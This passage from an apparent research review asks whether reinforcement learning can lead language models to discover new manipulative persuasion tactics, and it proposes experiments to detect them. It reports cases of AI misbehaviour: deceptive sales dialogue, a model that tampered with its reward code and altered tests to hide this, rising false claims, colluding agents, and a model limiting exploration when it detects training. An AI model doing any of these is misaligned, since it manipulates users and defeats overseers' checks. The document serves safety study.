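RL also improved existing methods only when the problems were harder than those in SFT. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues used problems of the same length as in SFT, the models that knew one method became slightly worse at longer problems. The model that knew both methods still improved, from 47% to 60%, by choosing better between them. Training on listeners who are easy to persuade might similarly teach a model which of its tactics to use, without making the tactics much better.

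### Agents that search for information

An agent can gather information between steps, so RL may have more scope to create abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines this and defines PASS@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction, such as searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may have to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality, and repeating the first search cannot replace the second.

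Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, half of which needed linked searches. They then gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 new linked questions, with up to five rounds per attempt. It solved 81, up from 77 for the starting model, gaining five questions and losing one. With one attempt per question, it solved 33.5%, slightly less than the starting model's 36.3%. This is the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

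The trained model gained five questions and lost one, which is weak evidence that RL can create a strategy. Even if the starting model solves a question once in 100 attempts, it has a 53% chance of failing all 64. If RL had no effect, six changed results would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which the training did not cover, the trained model gained three and lost three.

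The comparison with SFT is more convincing. SFT on expert solutions to the same 200 questions reduced the linked questions solved to 73. The RL model could solve nine questions that the SFT model could not, and the SFT model could solve one that the RL model could not, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time. SFT also reduced the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while RL raised it to 45. So imitation can narrow a model's range when the examples are few and similar, even though Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model widened it.

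Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. No finite test can establish that the starting model would never succeed. Hardly anything would count as expansion, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to RL shifting probability towards strategies the model already had.

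### From elicitation to creation

Li and Liu try to settle such disputes with their idea of accessible support, the range of behaviour a model can produce in practice. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within this range more reliable, and creates one if it extends the range. They describe four regimes, which the table illustrates with examples from persuasion.

| Regime | Behaviour before training | Example |
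|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common, and well covered by the training examples or preferences | A model that often agrees with users comes to agree almost every time |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but it appears with enough samples | A false deadline goes from one sales conversation in 10,000 to half of them |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Requires a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes | A model gradually turns a user against each friend who might advise her |
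| Unsupported | Out of reach for this model, budget and training process | A model blackmails a user with a secret that it has no way of learning |

RL can produce a large and sudden improvement by tail reweighting alone, because rewards change probabilities exponentially. The main evidence that this has happened is that the starting model already produces the behaviour when given more attempts. To cross a barrier, the training process has to preserve promising partial attempts, for example by searching over several continuations or rewarding intermediate steps. Li and Liu therefore credit such discoveries to the whole training system rather than to RL itself.

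The study of the invented language complicates this account, because it used no search and rewarded only the final answer. Its mix of easy and hard problems may have had the same effect as rewarding intermediate steps. Human listeners could provide a similar mix, since some people are much easier to persuade than others.

### Three ways for a tactic to be new

A tactic that becomes noticeable after RL could be new in three ways.

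- **New frequency.** The starting model occasionally tells shoppers that an offer ends tonight when it does not. After RL, it does so in most conversations.
- **New combination.** A shopping assistant asks a user what kind of parent she wants to be. Later, when she hesitates over an expensive pushchair, it repeats her answer back to her. The starting model could ask about values and could quote users, but it never did one in preparation for the other.
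- **New element.** Suppose that people agree more readily when every reply in a long conversation is slightly shorter than the last, and that nobody has ever noticed this. No text would describe the tactic, and the starting model would almost never write twenty such replies in a row by chance.

There is good evidence from reasoning tasks that RL produces new frequencies, and fairly good evidence that it can produce new combinations. The legal shortcuts in the invented language count as combinations because each was equivalent to several known rules. The approval-trained model that targeted people who liked red also produced a combination, joining a familiar kind of advice to a new cue.

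The evidence that RL can create new elements is much weaker. RL might still produce the shrinking replies if short runs of them already worked a little. If reply lengths vary at random, four replies in a row will go from longest to shortest about once in 24 times, which is often enough for RL to reinforce the pattern.

Whether a tactic counts as an element or a combination of elements depends on how finely one divides it, since any message is a combination of familiar words. Researchers therefore need to settle on a list of elements before training. A combination may also be new to the model but familiar to people. For example, salespeople have long reminded customers of their earlier statements.

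### What carries over to persuasion

The sampling arithmetic also applies to persuasion, because the training algorithms are the same, but success is much harder to measure. A program can check a thousand proofs in the same way, whereas hearing one appeal changes how a person responds to the next. People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the message. If 5% of people report a new opinion whatever they read, a useless message shown to 1,024 people will almost certainly seem to succeed at least once. A pass@k test for persuasion should therefore count whether a tactic appears in the text. Testing whether the tactic works requires a separate experiment with many people.

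Training would also have to rely on a less dependable reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, contrast rewards that follow a fixed rule with those from a reward model, which developers often use because human judgements are expensive. As RL changes the policy, it produces text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Pan and colleagues add that small changes in wording can alter its scores substantially. A tactic that emerges from such training may exploit a mistake in the reward model and have no effect on people.

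In one respect, reinforcement learning may build strategies gradually more easily for persuasion than for maths. Part of a tactic may shift an opinion by a few points and earn part of the reward, whereas a maths answer is usually either right or wrong.

### An experiment that could show a new tactic

To show that reinforcement learning had created a manipulative tactic, researchers would have to establish that the starting model could not practically produce it, that the tactic influences people, and that it does so by manipulation.

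1. **List the known elements.** Before training, the researchers define the persuasive elements they already know. Coders can give a message several labels, and they describe in words anything that fits none of them.
2. **Give the starting model an equal sampling budget.** If RL will sample a million conversations, the researchers sample a million from the starting model too. They use the same situations, listeners, number of turns and sampling settings. They also sample extra conversations in which they ask for unusual tactics, because a tactic that the model can produce on request is not new to it.
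3. **Train the model and keep every conversation.** The records will show whether a tactic appeared all at once or developed from parts that earned rewards separately.
4. **Search both sets of conversations.** A program looks for the candidate tactic and people read the matches. The researchers hide known examples among the conversations to measure how many the program misses. If it misses very few and finds none in the starting model's million, the tactic's rate there is probably below 3 in a million.
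5. **Test selection by itself.** The researchers use the same reward to choose the best of the starting model's conversations. If these persuade people as well as the trained model does, there is no need to suppose that RL created anything.
6. **Test the tactic on new people.** Volunteers discuss a harmless subject, and the researchers explain the experiment to them afterwards. One group at random reads messages that use the tactic, another reads the same messages without it, and a third reads a warning about the tactic first. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes about 250 people in each. If the warning removes much of the effect, the tactic depends on people not recognising it, which is what makes it manipulative.

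Without the equal sampling budget, researchers could mistake a rare tactic for a new one. A tactic that the starting model uses once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,024, but it would appear about ten times in an RL run of a million conversations even if its rate never rose.

If the starting model's conversations contain the complete tactic, RL has changed only its frequency. If they contain all of its parts but never together, RL has combined them. A tactic that is missing from those conversations, works on people and does not fit the list would be a new element. To learn whether it is also new to human writing, researchers would have to search the pretraining text, which requires a model with public training data, such as OLMo 3.

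None of the approval or persuasion studies described earlier ran this experiment. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and Hackenburg and colleagues' method of choosing among replies left the model unchanged. Ju and colleagues, who saw "other strategy" become more common in one model, labelled fewer than 2,000 messages per model and had no human listeners.

An easier first step would be to program a simulated listener with a weakness that no human text describes. For example, it might agree more readily after the conversation has covered weather, bread and bridges, in that order. Researchers could test whether RL finds the sequence when they reward only the complete version, and whether it does so sooner when they give a small reward for each topic. This would test, without manipulating real people, how well RL can search for conversational tactics, but it could not show whether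 people have undiscovered weaknesses.

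## What keeps a manipulative tactic from being found

Premise 4 of the head-start argument is that a model samples the tactics it already has often enough for reinforcement learning (RL) to strengthen them. This is clearly true of simple flattery, because models agree with users so often. It is much less certain for rare tactics and for schemes that take a whole conversation, because several features of training make these hard for RL to find. Developers have ways around most of these obstacles, and usually adopt them for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

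### Safety training

Developers train chat models on examples of honest and careful answers. This makes the models more likely to produce such answers and less likely to produce manipulative ones, so RL has fewer manipulative samples to reinforce.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting rate matters. They used RL to reward models for producing a film quotation word for word. Before RL, they trained one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often, left another copy alone, and trained a third to avoid it. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained the quotation before and after RL.

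| Model | Trained to produce it | Unmodified | Trained to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

The largest unmodified model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. The two smallest produced it about once in 200 to 300 attempts, which gave RL something to reinforce. But the quotation spread too slowly to become dominant before training ended.

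Suppression blocked learning completely here, but ordinary safety training is much less precise. Clay and colleagues trained directly against one sentence, but people can word a guilt trip in countless ways, and safety examples can cover only some of them.

Safety training also seems to leave much deception in place. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models talk to each other in four kinds of dialogue. In one, a seller who knows the true features of a house tries to persuade a buyer to view it. Even when the instructions did not mention deception, the eight models tested were deceptive in about 26% of turns. Models trained with human feedback averaged 43%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the models had something to sell and the listeners had no instruction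 to be suspicious. The rates also depend on another language model's judgment of what counted as deceptive. But a behaviour anywhere near this common is easy for RL to find, which may help explain why the safety-trained model in the approval experiments learned to give harmful advice so quickly.

Developers can make deception rarer by training against it specifically. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to penalise dialogue that left the listener with false beliefs, and the resulting model was 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models.

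### Shrinking variety

RL makes successful outputs more common, so the model samples fewer alternatives as training goes on. Researchers measure the variety of a model's outputs as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many outputs and low when it concentrates on a few. A steep drop in entropy during training is called entropy collapse.

Suppose a model opens conversations in eight ways, each equally often. Friendly openings score well early on, and RL raises one of them to 93%, leaving 1% for each of the others. A tactic that starts with one of those other openings could once occur in one conversation in eight, but now in only one in 100. If it also needs a second move whose frequency has fallen by the same amount, the combination goes from 1 in 64 conversations to 1 in 10,000. A manipulative tactic that would have scored higher than friendliness may therefore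 disappear from the samples before RL reinforces it.

A model's answers can become less varied even when the reward carries no information. Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3 on 100 maths prompts with random rewards. The answers it already gave most often received the most rewards by chance, and its entropy fell slightly. Its score on a school maths test dropped from 86% to about 32%.

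Some training methods add a small bonus for entropy, the variety in a model's outputs, but more variety does not necessarily mean better exploration. When Clay and colleagues trained a model with random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, entropy rose sharply and the model's scores collapsed on every test they tracked. A model in that state produces many new outputs, but few would be persuasive.

### The penalty for drifting

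The penalty for moving away from the starting model adds up over a conversation, so it is largest for long tactics. Suppose a tactic takes ten moves, the starting model makes each with a probability of 1%, given the moves before it, and only the complete tactic earns a reward of 1. Making one such move routine adds ln 100, or about 4.6 units, to the divergence from the starting model, and making all ten routine adds about 46. The best policy under the penalty will use the tactic at least half the time only if the penalty's strength, β, is below 1/46, or about 0.022. For a one-move tactic, β could be ten times as large.

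As Li and Liu argue, a strong penalty mostly limits RL to reweighting behaviour near the starting model. But current penalties are often weak. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes a strength of 0.001 as the current standard for reasoning tasks. At that strength, the penalty would hardly discourage even the ten-move tactic, although the model would still have to sample it.

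### Rewards that come late

A sales conversation may last twenty turns, with a reward only at the end. Simple RL methods then give every word the model wrote the same credit. If the sale succeeds, an irrelevant joke gets as much reinforcement as the false deadline that closed the deal. Over many conversations the joke's credit averages out, because the joke appears in failed sales about as often as in successful ones.

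This averaging can take a long time. Suppose a move raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 55% and appears in 1% of conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 800 conversations with the move, and therefore about 80,000 in total. RL has to learn from the same noisy results, although it doesn't run a statistical test.

The VinePPO method assigns credit more precisely by restarting the model many times from points partway through a response and comparing success rates before and after each step. This works only if some continuations succeed. It also can't be used on people, because nobody can return a customer to the middle of a conversation and try a different reply.

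### The cost of practising on people

RL needs a great deal of practice. Crowd workers received 15 cents for each short negotiation in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). At that price, a training run of 1,000 steps with 16,384 conversations per step would cost about $2.5 million. If each conversation took nine minutes, people would have to spend about 2.5 million hours talking to the model.

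Few researchers could afford this, but a company with a popular chatbot gets the conversations for free. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a figure of over 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in mid-2025. If one in 40 of them rated one conversation, the company would have enough for the whole run in a week. However, a company can't easily update its public model a thousand times.

### Schemes that pay only when complete

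Some manipulative schemes bring no reward until the last step. A chatbot might ask about a user's friends, cast doubt on each of them, present itself as the only one who understands her, and finally persuade her to buy a more expensive subscription. If only the purchase is rewarded, the earlier steps may even reduce the reward, because many users would leave when a chatbot criticised their friends, and RL would then make the criticism rarer.

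Communication is hard to evolve for the same reason, since it requires both a signal and a response. According to *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, either may be useless or harmful without the other, so evolution can easily lose one that appears alone.

A useless step can still survive by luck. *Regulatory mechanism predates the evolution of self-organizing capacity in simulated ant-like robots* describes robots that could evolve to follow scent trails and to give way to each other. Following trails didn't work alone because the robots got stuck in traffic. In most simulations, giving way evolved first, when it had no effect on success, and later helped trail-following spread. RL can also leave a harmless habit in place until it becomes useful. But each part of a parasite's control over its host usually has to help a little, or at least do no harm, when it first appears.

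Human text lets a language model avoid some of this difficulty, because it contains complete schemes. A model that has read many accounts of confidence tricks may treat the first move as the start of a familiar story. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes the first move of a five-move tactic 1% of the time and follows each move with the next half the time. The complete tactic would then appear about once in 1,600 conversations, compared with once in 10 billion if every move had a probability of 1%. The intermediate moves don't have to earn a reward in training, because people have already worked out the sequence. However, safety training may stop the model from continuing after the first move.

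A model that could tell it was in training might also limit its own exploration by avoiding outputs that the reward would reinforce.

### Rewarding partial success

Developers can make a rare behaviour easier to learn by rewarding progress towards it. Clay and colleagues tried this on a competition maths problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 4% of the time. When they rewarded only the right answer, RL raised the success rate to about 10%. When they also gave credit for five intermediate steps, the rate rose to 92%, and some of the solutions differed from the one they had used to train another copy of the model.

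They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviours that the starting model had almost no chance of producing. But 4% is well above zero, so this example shows the model getting better faster at something it could already do. The copy trained to avoid the right answer still never gave it, but it earned more partial credit as training went on, so it was relearning the intermediate steps.

Partial credit can also lead a model to produce only an approximation. When Clay and colleagues rewarded near misses in the quotation task, the copies trained to produce the quotation gave an exact match less often than with the all-or-nothing reward.

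A seller could reward a sales assistant for each sign that a customer is becoming more interested, such as a question about price or a phone number. This would reduce the problem of late rewards and help the assistant learn a long sales pitch. If the most effective pitch is manipulative, the same rewards would help the assistant learn that pitch.

### Starting with easier targets

Another approach is to mix in easier tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh gave a small model a map with ten paths of ten points each, all leading out from the centre, and asked for the path to a particular end point. The model never succeeded, so it never earned a reward. VinePPO failed, as did a method that rewards progress and a method that encourages the model to produce at least one success among many varied attempts.

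The model learned the task when half of its training maps had only five paths of five points. It succeeded on these first and then gradually on the larger maps. Some other easy maps did not help. With maps of two paths, the model often learned to explore two paths and then guess. With paths of two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Similarly, a sales model trained on customers who buy anything may learn to ask for the sale immediately, which would not prepare it for sceptical customers. Training on customers who need a little persuading would be more useful.

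Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks leading from sycophancy towards reward tampering. One task rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward. It changed the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered tests that might have revealed the change. A model without this training never changed the code to increase its reward in 100,000 trials.

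A success rate of about 1 in 730 is low, but RL could easily find the behaviour because a training step with 16,384 attempts would contain about 22 examples. Without the earlier tasks, the rate was probably below 3 in 100,000, or at most one example every two steps. The easier tasks therefore made the severe behaviour at least 40 times as common, although nobody had rewarded it.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became more misaligned on a range of tests at about the time they learned to cheat for reward. Misalignment did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Prompts that described the cheating as acceptable largely prevented the increase. So learning one exploit can make others more common before they have earned any reward, but this seems to depend on how the model interprets what it is being rewarded for.

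### Imitating people first

Supervised fine-tuning on human examples can give a model a complete sequence of moves that it would rarely produce by chance. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade potential car buyers to accept follow-up contact on WeChat. They began with about 50,000 transcripts of real sales calls, then used RL with simulated customers. In the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 simulated customers, and each model had three conversations with each customer.

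| Model | Training | Customers who agreed at least once | False or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Imitation only | 4.8% | 10.3% |
| 4 billion parameters | RL with a fixed customer model | 37.2% | 9.7% |
| 4 billion parameters | RL with a customer model that also learns | 53.4% | 28.6% |
| 9 billion parameters | Imitation only | 62.8% | 2.5% |
| 9 billion parameters | RL with a fixed customer model | 78.8% | 13.5% |
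| 9 billion parameters | RL with a customer model that also learns | 89.6% | 8.5% |

(The fixed customer model in these rows is the same size as the seller.)

Imitation gave both sellers enough successes for RL to build on, even though the smaller one succeeded very rarely. In three of the four comparisons, RL made false claims much more common than they were after imitation alone. The reward included a judge's score for each turn but depended mainly on the outcome of the call, so it may not have discouraged false claims enough. The experiment does not establish whether the false claims helped win customers over or just became more common as the models said more.

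### Practising on simulated users

Simulated users avoid the cost of human ones and let researchers replay a conversation from any point. But a model can learn tactics that work only on the simulator. Lewis and colleagues found this in 2017 with a negotiation over books, hats and balls, in which each player had private values for the items. A perfect score was 10, and players who failed to agree got nothing.

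A small network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It was then improved with reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitation model, with planning, or with both. To plan, the system generated ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the highest expected score.

| System | Score against imitation model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
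|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| RL and planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Combining RL with planning raised the score by more than half against the imitation model but brought no gain against people, because many of them walked away. The system often repeated the same demand in different words, and people preferred getting nothing to giving in.

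Wang and colleagues repeated this negotiation task with modern models and found that the problem persisted. A model trained against a fixed copy of Qwen reached a deal with Qwen 90% of the time, but only 79% of the time with GLM-5.2 and 60% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By contrast, a model trained against DeepSeek did about as well with GLM-5.2 as with DeepSeek itself. Training both negotiators together, each with its own reward, worked even better. In the sales task, however, giving the seller and customer a shared reward led them to collude. They developed habits that raised their score without making the seller any better with other customers.

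### Learning to deceive with few examples

Older systems that learned with little or no human text give some idea of how much the head start helps. The negotiation systems built by Lewis and colleagues learned from a few thousand short dialogues and had no other pretraining. The researchers found many cases in which a system showed interest in an item that was worthless to it, then gave the item up as if making a concession. They described this as learning to deceive without explicit human design.

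In the published example, the system values only the two hats. It first offers the human the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books that are worthless to it. When the human refuses, it asks for just the hats, gets them and scores 10 out of 10. This could be a deliberate false concession, but a system that simply asks for too much and then retreats would write the same messages.

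The example also falls short of invention from scratch. It comes from the version that combined RL with planning, which chose among ten messages the network had already generated. People were generally honest in the training dialogues, so a deceptive message would have been unlikely, but planning can pick an unlikely message if it appears among the ten. RL by itself was poorly suited to learning a false opening, because Lewis and colleagues gave more credit to words near the end of a dialogue. With their discount factor of 0.95 per word, a word 50 places from the end received about 8% as much credit as the last word.

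### Bluffing without human examples

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker program Pluribus is a clearer case of deception learned from scratch. In 2019, it beat professional players at six-player Texas hold'em. It had learned its basic strategy in eight days by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play and without any human games, and it learned to bluff because bluffing won more chips.

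Suppose a poker player bets $100 into a $100 pot. If she bets only with strong hands, her opponent should always fold weaker ones, so her first bluff wins the pot. Bluffing stays profitable until about a third of her bets are bluffs. At that point, an opponent who calls loses $100 two times in three and wins $200 the other time, and so breaks even.

None of the main obstacles applies to bluffing in poker. A bluff takes one move, with no intermediate steps, and its result is known by the end of the hand. The program can play as many hands as it needs, and because the rules are known, it can calculate what it would have won by choosing differently. Brown and Sandholm's training method used such calculations, so a good move could receive credit even if it was rare. The opponent's weakness also comes from the rules of the game rather than from anything peculiar to people.

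### Strategies that do not suit human players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe, and success depends on temporary alliances. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA to play a version in which players cannot send messages, without using any human games. DORA played better than people in a two-player variant. In the full game, its strategy was incompatible with the strategies of programs that had learned from human games.

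In a two-player game of pure competition, a sound strategy works against anyone, but with seven players, success also depends on conventions, such as which moves count as an offer of peace. A group of programs can settle on conventions that work well among themselves but mean nothing to anyone else, just as people can drive safely on the left in one country and on the right in another.

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new program with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. The program came first in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. The penalty limited its search but kept it close to strategies that made sense to people. The penalty that keeps a language model close to human text may likewise make unfamiliar manipulative tactics harder to find, while the tactics that remain are more likely to work on people.

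### Robots that evolved to withhold information

Evolution can also find simple forms of deception without examples to copy. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes small robots with random "genes" that set the connections in their control networks. The robots that performed best passed on their genes, with random mutations. In one experiment, predators and prey evolved a series of strategies within 100 generations. Some predators backed against a white wall and waited for fast-moving prey. The prey's sensors detected a predator less easily than the wall. No strategy lasted, because the other side soon evolved a response.

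In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), robots competed for food in an arena. Each could emit blue light that the others could see. At first the robots emitted light at random, but they gathered near the food, so the area around it became bright and attracted competitors. Robots that stayed dark near food kept more of it, and selection quickly favoured them. According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, about 60% of the robots never emitted light near food after around 500 generations, while about 10% still did so most of the time.

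The robots never completely stopped giving away information. As the light became a less reliable guide to food, concealing it brought less benefit, so selection for concealment weakened until it was balanced by new mutations. Flattery in a language model could level off in a similar way. If users learn to ignore it, it earns less reward, and RL does less to make it more common.

Turning off a light is a very simple deception. Even the first robot to do it benefited, and the response it exploited had evolved in the same arena. *After 150 years of watching* discusses an earlier experiment from Floreano's laboratory in which deceptive signals also emerged, and suggests that behaviour can work as deception without being very complex.

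### What human text adds

Search without examples was enough to produce bluffing and concealment because the learner could easily practise on its target or a good substitute, and even the earliest version of the tactic worked well enough to be rewarded. Some manipulation of people also meets these conditions. A chatbot with millions of users could learn that agreement gets better ratings even if its training text contained no flattery, provided that it could already write a reply.

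For longer schemes, human text greatly shortens the search by supplying sequences that people have already tested. It also supplies tactics suited to human targets, which neither DORA nor the robots could learn. A program that had only talked to copies of itself might become very good at manipulating them without learning that people feel guilty about leaving a friend alone.
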